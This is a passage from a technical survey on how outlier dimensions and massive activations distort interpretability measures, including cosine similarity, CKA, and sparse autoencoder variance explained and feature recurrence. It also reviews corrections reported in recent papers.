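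Paulo and Belrose also used the task to test whether activation strength carries meaning. In this version, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one at a different strength from the rest. Llama 3.1 70B identified a weak activation among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong activation among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Strong activations therefore seem to share something that weak ones lack, and a score that treats all activations alike would not reflect this difference.

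## Similarity between whole activation vectors

The scores in the last section describe one unit across many inputs. Researchers also compare the whole activation vectors of two inputs, for instance to see whether a model represents two words similarly. These comparisons sum over dimensions instead of tokens, so a few dimensions with very large values affect the result most.

### Cosine similarity

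The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of activation vectors u and v is the sum of the contributions from each dimension. Dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Cosine similarity is Pearson's r without the subtraction of means, so the two are equal when each vector's entries average zero. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) found in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* that this nearly holds for GloVe, fastText and word2vec, three older models that give each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers. Only 0.03% of the vectors had a mean above 0.05 in absolute value. Cosine similarity is therefore sensitive to extreme values, as Pearson's r is, and they proposed using Spearman correlation instead,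 which ranks the 300 entries within each vector.

They tested both measures on word pairs from SimLex-999, a set of human similarity ratings, and on sentence pairs, representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors. The table shows the agreement with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the percentage of SimLex-999 word vectors that passed a normality test.

| Model | Passed normality test | Words, cosine | Words, Spearman | Sentences (2016 set), cosine | Sentences (2016 set), Spearman |
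|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 4% | 40.8 | 46.0 | 51.4 | 62.1 |
| fastText | 76% | 50.3 | 50.4 | 64.3 | 73.0 |
| word2vec | 94% | 44.2 | 43.9 | 64.7 | 64.6 |

Ranking helped where the vectors had outliers and made little difference where they were close to normal. The fastText results fit this pattern too. Most of the word vectors passed the normality test, but almost none of the sentence vectors did, because the vectors for very common words have outliers and those words appear in nearly every sentence.

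Ranking can also lower scores. On another set of word pairs, it reduced word2vec's score from 77.2 to 75.8, a statistically significant loss. Even GloVe's score fell from 42.6 to 35.9 on one set of sentence pairs. A normality test is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to when ranks will help.

### Rogue dimensions in transformers

Timkey and van Schijndel asked the same question about transformers, where a word's vector depends on its context. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and calculated how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity. One might expect this average to be near zero, because random tokens mostly have unrelated meanings. Timkey and van Schijndel then removed the dimension that contributed most, recomputed every similarity, and calculated r², the squared Pearson correlation between the old and new values.

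| Model and layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the top dimension | r² without that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |

Activation vectors in all four transformers have 768 dimensions. In BERT's layer 11, similarities computed without one of these dimensions explain less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities, so that dimension largely determined which tokens looked similar. In GPT-2, similarities computed without the top three dimensions explain 23.2% of the variance (r² = 0.232).

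Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions". Many respond to punctuation or a token's position rather than its meaning. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at the start of a text had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for pairs elsewhere.

The share of the average and the r² measure different things. A large constant value raises every similarity by about the same amount and leaves the order of the pairs intact, whereas a large value that varies from token to token changes the order. Euclidean distance is immune to constants, because they cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. In BERT's final layer, removing the highest-variance dimension left an r² of 0.990 for Euclidean distance, while removing the top contributor to cosine similarity left only 0.213. (For RoBERTa and XLNet, the paper lists identical figures for the two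 measures in every layer, which looks like a copying error.)

### Standardising, removing components and ranking

Three corrections are common. Standardisation subtracts each dimension's mean over a sample of tokens and divides by its standard deviation. "All-but-the-top" also subtracts the means, then removes the first few principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Ranking replaces each value with its rank within its own vector.

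The table applies them to an invented model with 768 dimensions, 767 of which are standard normal. In the first two rows, the remaining dimension is close to 100 on every token. In the last two, it is 100 on half the tokens and −100 on the other half. "Related" tokens have a correlation of 0.5 across the 767 ordinary dimensions, and "unrelated" tokens have none. The figures exclude sampling noise.

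| Pair of tokens | Raw cosine | Means subtracted | Top component also removed | Standardised | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, both near 100 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Related, both near 100 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated, both at 100 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Related, one at 100 and one at −100 | −0.89 | −0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Subtracting each dimension's mean removes a constant offset but does not reduce a large variance. Ranking the entries limits the effect of either, since a dimension ranked first in both vectors adds only 0.004 to Spearman's ρ. Pearson's r on the raw vectors would not help, because it subtracts the average of each vector's entries, which is only about 0.13 here.

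Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrections on four sets of human similarity ratings, representing each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation worked best, with consistent gains except in BERT's early layers. Ranking improved results in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation did. Subtracting only the means failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, whose rogue dimensions have very high variance.

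The results of all-but-the-top depended on the number of components removed. With seven removed, similarities from the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 agreed poorly with human judgments. Removing one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number significantly improved agreement for GPT-2's final layer.

Earlier work had found that similarities in the last layers of these models hardly matched human ratings, which suggested that the layers lose word meaning as they specialise in predicting text. After the corrections, later layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. The later layers still held word meaning, but a few dimensions that had little to do with meaning had obscured it. The result covers only the meanings of single words, so it doesn't show that later layers preserve other information.

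### Does the model need its dominant dimensions?

These corrections could hide something important if they shrink a dimension that is large because the model relies on it. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting each dimension in the last four layers to zero and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the rogue dimensions, which dominated cosine similarity, had almost no effect on predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between a dimension's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller, and rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones.

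This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to importance. A dimension can have very large values and still be irrelevant if later weights barely use it, or if it raises the score of every next word equally. But Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each dimension after the step that rescales the vector, so they would have missed a dimension that matters because it changes the scale of all the others. They also tested only late layers, while the massive activations of current models occur mostly in intermediate layers.

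Even if a dominant dimension is essential, subtracting a constant from it loses no information about which texts are alike. Standardisation also keeps the dimension if it varies, and gives it the same weight as the others. Removing a component discards its information, so it requires better evidence that the component is a nuisance.

### Newer models and rarity weighting

Corrections that worked on GPT-2 and BERT are less reliable on a newer model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 9B to match items between systems, for example to find the Metamath version of a theorem written in Lean 4 (both are languages for computer-checked proofs). They averaged the layer 20 vectors over each item's tokens and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, in which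 each item counts as 1 if the right candidate comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

| Task | Raw cosine | 1 component removed | 36 components removed | Standardised | SAE features | SAE features, weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.531 | 0.728 | 0.707 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.151 | 0.401 | 0.257 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
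| Columns of data tables | 0.766 | 0.761 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.685 | 0.856 |
| YAGO to Wikidata categories | 0.860 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.250 | 0.714 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

Standardisation helped with theorems and translation but hurt with data tables and categories. Removing 36 components, about 1% of the dimensions, helped with theorems but made translation much worse. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction varies equally, was best for categories (0.964) and worst for translation (0.136). The best correction therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a researcher who tried only one of these tasks could recommend a correction that does poorly on the others.

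The last two columns replace the model's dimensions with the features of an SAE. This didn't help by itself, because a few features fire on nearly everything. One, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of tokens in ordinary text. It was among the five largest contributors to the unweighted similarity in 99% of the correct matches that Yang and colleagues examined.

They borrowed a remedy from text search, where a shared rare word says more than a shared "the". Each feature's activation is multiplied by

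max(0, log(N / (1 + n_f)))

where N is the number of items and n_f is the number on which the feature fires. With 1,000 items, a feature that fires on all of them has a weight of 0, one that fires on half has 0.69, and one that fires on 10 has 4.5. Both vectors carry the weight, so the rarest of these features counts about 43 times as much as the one that fires on half the items, if their activations are equal.

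Weighted similarity beat unweighted similarity by 0.11 to 0.66 in all 78 runs of a comparison across layers, SAEs and models. In a separate analysis of correct matches from ten tasks, features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens accounted for 56–91% of unweighted similarity, depending on the task, but only 0–6% of weighted similarity.

The 78 runs cover only two tasks, matching Lean 4 theorems with HOL Light and with Metamath, each in 39 configurations. The gains on those tasks were unusually large. Weighting raised the score for matching computer programs only from 0.449 to 0.464, and with Llama 3.1 8B it lowered the score slightly, from 0.448 to 0.442. The results also depend on the data used to calculate rarity. When Yang and colleagues used general text instead of the items they were matching, the Metamath score fell from 0.661 to 0.190.

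Ranking the activations would not have had the same effect as rarity weighting. Only about 114 of this SAE's 131,072 features fire on a typical token and the rest tie at zero, so Spearman correlation mostly measures how many active features two vectors share. The notation feature would lose its large magnitude but still count as much as a rare feature for "fees and payment structures". Rarity weighting instead uses how often each feature fires elsewhere, which neither vector contains.

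### Centred kernel alignment

Cosine similarity requires two vectors with the same number of dimensions, so it cannot directly compare a layer of 768 units with one of 4,096. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing layers and networks. CKA measures how closely the pairwise similarities between inputs in one layer match those in another.

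To compute the common linear version, one runs the same n inputs through both layers and subtracts each dimension's mean. For each layer, one then takes the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives two n × n matrices, K and L. CKA is the cosine similarity of these matrices, read as two long lists:

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²)

CKA lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change its value. If each layer has only one unit, CKA is the square of Pearson's r, and *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes CKA as a generalisation of that quantity.

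CKA is even more sensitive than r to a single extreme input. The dot product of an input's activation vector with itself is the vector's squared length, and the CKA formula squares that again. An input whose vector is 10 times as long as the others therefore adds 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares through this term.

Suppose two layers have 1,000 independent, standard normal dimensions each, and a researcher compares them on 10,000 inputs. The table shows what happens when one input becomes longer than the rest.

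| Length of the extreme input, relative to the others | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated layers, input extreme in both | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Identical layers, input then moved in one | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

One input in 10,000 can make unrelated layers look identical or identical layers look unrelated.

### When a few inputs decide the result

A few inputs sometimes dominate CKA in practice. Large image classifiers often have long runs of consecutive layers with a CKA near 1, which appear as bright blocks on a heatmap of all pairs of layers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images. The layers in a block all had a dominant first principal component. When two layers both have one, their CKA reduces to the squared cosine similarity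 between their scores on that component. A few images had scores orders of magnitude above the median.

Those few images shared a simple property, such as a blue background in one training run and a white background in another. Plain blue images activated the layers of the network from the blue-background run even more strongly. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest scores, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

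The layers shared a strong response to certain backgrounds, and the high CKA correctly reflected this, but it does not show that they represent most images in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues also removed the blocks by penalising the dominant component during training, without harming performance on new images. This is a second piece of evidence that a network can do without a dominant direction.

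Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving the activations for any subset of inputs, even a single input, far enough in one direction can sharply lower the CKA between a layer's original and altered activations. They then moved some of a trained classifier's activations for 10,000 images in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both the original and altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

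They also trained a network to produce any CKA heatmap they chose, including one shaped like a Christmas tree, while keeping its outputs the same. Maximising the similarity of all layers lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.5%, and minimising it gave 85.4%. Training alone led the network to exploit the weakness, by pushing part of one class far from the other images.

These experiments show that CKA can fail to track a network's behaviour, but not that this happens often in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter the changes they tested, and they recommend reporting several measures rather than abandoning CKA.

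### Recent corrections to CKA

Debiasing addresses the 0.09 in the first column of the table. Unrelated layers with d independent dimensions of equal variance have a CKA of about d/(n + d) on n inputs, so with 1,000 dimensions and 100 inputs, their CKA would be about 0.91. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues for an estimator without this bias. The problem is most likely in studies with few inputs, such as *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which calculates linear CKA over the tokens of one query at a time. Real activations vary along fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the bias is smaller than the formula suggests.

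The debiased estimator leaves out each input's product with itself, so it would stay near 0 throughout the table's first row. It doesn't help when several extreme inputs point in the same direction, because it still includes their products with each other, which are also huge. Nguyen and colleagues were using a debiased version when they found the blocks. In a language model, the first tokens of many texts would cause the same problem.

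Another approach is to transform the activations before comparing them. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) clips feature values at the 95th percentile of their absolute size and scales every vector to length 1 before computing debiased CKA. Clipping limits the influence of dimensions with large values, but it also weakens rare, strong activations that carry meaning. Scaling limits the influence of long vectors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) subtracts the means and rescales, and reports higher similarity for nearly all pairs of models and measures, though higher scores are not necessarily more accurate.

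*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade et al., 2026) compares layers using the order of similarities between inputs rather than their sizes. Its triplet index takes three random inputs and checks whether the one closer to the first is the same in both layers. The index is the fraction of triplets for which this is true, so it is about 0.5 for unrelated layers, regardless of the number of inputs or dimensions.

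To test it, they compared a dataset with a copy in which they moved 2% of the inputs further and further away. CKA fell to nearly 0, and so did two measures based on nearest neighbours. A huge vector can have the largest dot product with many of the others, so these measures count it as their nearest neighbour. The triplet index stayed at about 0.94 on synthetic data, which is close to the worst case because 94% of triplets contain none of the moved inputs.

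The guarantee also limits what the index can detect. If 1% of inputs are of interest, they appear in only 3% of triplets, so even complete disagreement about them could lower the score by no more than 0.03. In the image classifiers, the triplet index would give little weight to the few images with blue or white backgrounds. This is appropriate for comparing how two layers treat typical images, but not for finding their strongest shared response. Computing CKA with and without the longest vectors, as Nguyen and colleagues did, serves both purposes.

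## Variance explained and feature importance in sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much of the variance in a model's activations it explains, and judge its features by how much ablating them worsens the model's performance. A single dominant direction can distort both measures, much as rogue dimensions distort cosine similarity.

### Splitting the unexplained variance

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares an SAE's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation vector:

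FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, x̄ is the average vector, and E means the average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing x̄. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

Any error vector has one part along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, and one part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up. The same is true of x − x̄. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

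FVU = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

where FVU_PC1 and FVU_rest are the same ratio calculated along PC1 and outside it. Total FVU is therefore an average weighted by variance. SAEs reconstruct a dominant PC1 almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w).

In a middle layer of GPT-2, the first principal component (PC1) has a share w of about 0.97 of the variance, and an SAE can leave only 0.4% of the total variance unexplained. But it leaves about 0.004 / 0.03, or 13%, of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

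In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured both figures in nine models and found the approximation accurate to within 0.2%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
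| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

By total FVU, the Qwen SAEs are 180 times better than the Gemma ones. Outside PC1 they are the worst of all nine.

Total FVU also depends on text length, because a massive activation on the first token makes up less of the variance in longer texts. A publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token texts but only 88.1% on 2,049-token texts. Its FVU outside PC1 improved slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

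### Important features that do not recur

If a feature matters to the model, a second SAE trained on the same data should find it too. Delisle and Tan tested this in ten models by training TopK SAEs with different random seeds on each model's middle layer. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token (here k = 64) and sets the rest to zero. They measured a feature's importance as the increase in the model's prediction loss when they set the feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a feature in the other SAE.

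| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
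| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, resembled the smaller Llama: 38% of its top 50 features recurred, compared with 56% of all its features.

Across models, recurrence in the top 50 falls as PC1's share rises, with a Pearson correlation of −0.93 but a Spearman correlation of only −0.73. The two seem to differ because the three models with the lowest PC1 shares lie far from the others and have high recurrence, so they largely determine Pearson's r. Among the six models in the table with a share above 93%, r is only −0.06, and Spearman's ρ gives more weight to the haphazard order of these six. The data therefore support a contrast between models with and without an overwhelming PC1, but not a steady trend.

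A rank correlation within each model would not have revealed the problem. Across all of a model's features, importance and recurrence have a rank correlation between 0.11 and 0.19, which suggests that important features recur slightly more often. The top 50 features by importance barely affect this correlation because they are less than 2% of the roughly 3,000 active features in a GPT-2 SAE. But researchers often select features from the top of an importance ranking, for instance to trace circuits.

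### How several features rebuild PC1

Suppose a token's activation vector, after subtracting the mean, has a component of 400 along PC1. An SAE can reproduce this component with one feature that points along PC1 and has an activation of 400.

It can also use two features, each at 60° to PC1, with opposite components along some other direction u. If both have an activation of 400, each contributes 200 along PC1. Their contributions along u are 346 and −346, which cancel, so the sum is 400 along PC1.

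Both solutions are exact and fit easily within a budget of 64 active features, so they have the same training loss. The vector u can point in any direction perpendicular to PC1, and the 60° angle can also vary, so there are infinitely many solutions. If two runs learned unrelated directions for u, the cosine similarity between their features would be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and none of the features would count as recurring.

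Setting one of the two features to zero leaves a reconstruction with 200 along PC1, half the correct value, and 346 along u, where the original vector had no component. The squared error is 160,000, of which 120,000 lies along u. Setting both features to zero would produce the same total error, but none of it along u. Ablating only one feature therefore removes information and also adds a false signal, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

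Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, removing only the part along PC1 did about 1% as much. The explanation is less complete for Llama-3.1-8B, where the part outside PC1 accounted for 71% of the damage.

They call these partly aligned features "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred. Features unrelated to PC1 recurred at the ordinary rate, and the few that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run.

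The low recurrence is partly due to the ablation method. In GPT-2, only 4% of the top 50 recurred under mean ablation, and the figure was the same when Delisle and Tan resampled from all of a feature's activations, including zeros. But 83% recurred when they changed the activation only where the feature fired and drew from its other non-zero values. Many tiles probably have similar activations whenever they fire, so this replacement leaves most of the cancellation intact. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred with the same method.

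PC1 still affects the model's predictions. Replacing its value with the overall average raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for each token position left the loss at 2.60, so in that model PC1 seems to act mainly as a fixed signal tied to position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

### Penalising magnitude and removing PC1

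The two tiles in the example have a total activation of 800, compared with 400 for a single aligned feature. A penalty on total activation should therefore favour the aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs, recurrence in the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

However, the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one aligned feature. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred. The penalty also needs tuning, since the same nominal strength left almost no features active in a separate set of GPT-2 runs.

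ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, an older design that penalises the sum of activations by default, had 95–100% recurrence in the top 50 of all eight models tested. Two newer designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, had the same problem as TopK.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to bypass PC1. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, this raised recurrence in the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also lowered FVU outside PC1, by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in each of the others. When a massive activation occurs, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1, and the bypass frees them to represent other information.

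For an existing SAE, one can instead exclude features from the importance ranking if their squared cosine similarity to PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed at most 4% of the active features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred.

The corrected rankings also seem to identify more useful features. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and edited them to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the tiles, the edits worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. These success rates are modest, and the bypass made little difference to the accuracy of probes trained on the features.

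FVU outside PC1 is not always the better guide to reconstruction quality, either. The table compares standard SAEs with SAEs trained after partial whitening, which shrinks the highest-variance directions relative to the others. The last column is the model's loss when it uses the reconstructions, so lower is better in every column.

| Model and SAE | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
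| Qwen-2.5-7B, standard | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, whitened | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| GPT-2, standard | 0.43% | 13.7% | 4.114 |
| GPT-2, whitened | 0.49% | 13.4% | 4.136 |

In both Qwen and GPT-2, whether whitening appears to help depends on whether FVU includes PC1. The loss supports the same conclusion as FVU outside PC1 for Qwen and total FVU for GPT-2, where whitening made the reconstruction of PC1 less accurate and improved that of the other directions only slightly. Reporting both versions of FVU avoids assuming that the dominant direction is a nuisance.

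### Where the problem is smaller

In the two Gemma models, the most important features recur more often than the rest, so the inversion does not appear. The problem also varies by layer. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction.

In some models, leaving out the first token is enough to keep PC1 from dominating the variance. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations also occur elsewhere. The Llama result depends on the special token that normally starts each text. Without that token, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after the first position was excluded. In GPT-2, ignoring the first position when ranking features raised recurrence in the top 50 from 5.5%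 to 70% without retraining.

The two versions of FVU give similar values for several public SAEs. The median ratio between them was 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, although it was 1.25 and 1.56 in the middle layers of the two Gemma Scope models. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each token's vector before encoding it, which shrinks the spikes. On the original scale, the ratio for one of these SAEs was 10.9.

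Qwen Scope, another collection of SAEs, was trained on data with extreme tokens removed. One of its SAEs explained 67% of the variance on ordinary tokens. Including the extreme tokens in the calculation, less than 1% of the total, raised this to 77%, although the FVU outside PC1 rose from 0.34 to 20.8. The score improved because of tokens that the SAE reconstructed very badly outside PC1.

None of the corrections makes SAEs reproducible as a whole. With or without the bypass, only 44–68% of all features recurred in the middle layers. In an early layer of Pythia-1.4B, the bypass lowered the share from 30% to 23%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of a widely used set of SAE tests, cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur across seeds. Massive activations therefore explain why the top of the importance ranking is unstable, but not why so many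 ordinary features differ between runs.

### Features that never fire

Outlier dimensions can also prevent features from ever firing. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou trace many of these dead features to dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same on every token.

At the start of training, a feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder weights w with the activation vector x. If μ is the average activation vector,

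w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 and the others vary with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the constant dimension adds about 10 to the pre-activation, so the feature fires on every token, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the feature never fires. In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive pre-activation is also dead if that pre-activation is never among the k largest.

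Their predictor is γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. If activations are roughly normal, the expected fraction of features that are dead at the start is

Φ(−C/γ) for ReLU, and about Φ(t − C/γ) for TopK when γ is large.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. C is 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens, and t is 2.42 for an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 features. With γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, the TopK formula gives 98%, which matches the measured rate. With γ = 8, as in a middle layer of ESM3, it gives 97%, but the measured rate was 83%. Heavy tails are one reason for such overestimates, because a rare extreme activation can make an otherwise silent feature fire.

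Across 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and DNA models, γ had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the TopK death rate and 0.82 with the ReLU death rate. Spearman correlation suits this comparison because the predicted curves keep rising but flatten out. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so they provide weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would.

These outliers differ from massive activations on a few tokens. A dimension that is 400 on one token in 1,000 and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 12.6, so it lowers γ if anything. This helps explain why GPT-2 has almost no dead features even though PC1 severely distorts its importance rankings. (Simon and colleagues also rescale each token's vector before calculating γ, which reduces the effect of spikes.)

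Training can revive dead features, but slowly. A feature whose pre-activation is always negative can recover only if the SAE's bias learns to subtract the mean. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

Subtracting the mean before training removes the cause of these dead features. It reduced the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 83% to almost zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one four times the size captured 73. Simon and colleagues usually subtract the geometric median instead, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean and worked better in some models.

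For the DNA model Evo1, 73% of features were still dead at the start after centring, but whitening fixed this. The features were dead because four of the model's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so only features aligned with those four can be among the k largest.

### Explaining variance without finding the true features

An SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the directions that produced the data, even when there are no outliers or dead features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on synthetic vectors with 100 dimensions. Each vector was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The most common directions were active in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

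Four kinds of SAE, trained with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them frequently active. A direction's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active, so the most frequently active 9% account for about 59% of the variance. An SAE can therefore miss nearly all the rare directions without explaining much less of the variance.

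Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every direction was equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The synthetic data has no dominant direction, so this result doesn't conflict with TopK's poor recurrence in real models with a large PC1.

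Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A JumpReLU SAE with this constraint explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. A constrained BatchTopK SAE scored about the same as an ordinary one on automated explanations (0.88 versus 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 versus 0.72).

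They conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. This is fair, but "near random" describes the constraint loosely. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with an unrelated target, so training can move it well toward that target. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, the variance explained by the BatchTopK SAE fell from 79% to 69%, while its editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

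## Linear probes on sparse and outlier-heavy activations

A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can train a linear probe to test whether the concept can be predicted linearly from a layer's activations, without first finding the model's features. This is a narrower task than the one SAEs are used for, but the same rare firings and oversized dimensions can make probe results misleading.

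### How a probe is trained

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension. Its score for an activation vector x is w·x + b, and a positive score means that the concept is probably present. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise

L = average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))) + λ Σ wⱼ²

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the others. The first part is the log loss of logistic regression. The second, an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't fit accidents of the training data. An L1 penalty uses |wⱼ| instead of wⱼ² and sets most weights to exactly zero. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples that the probe has not seen.

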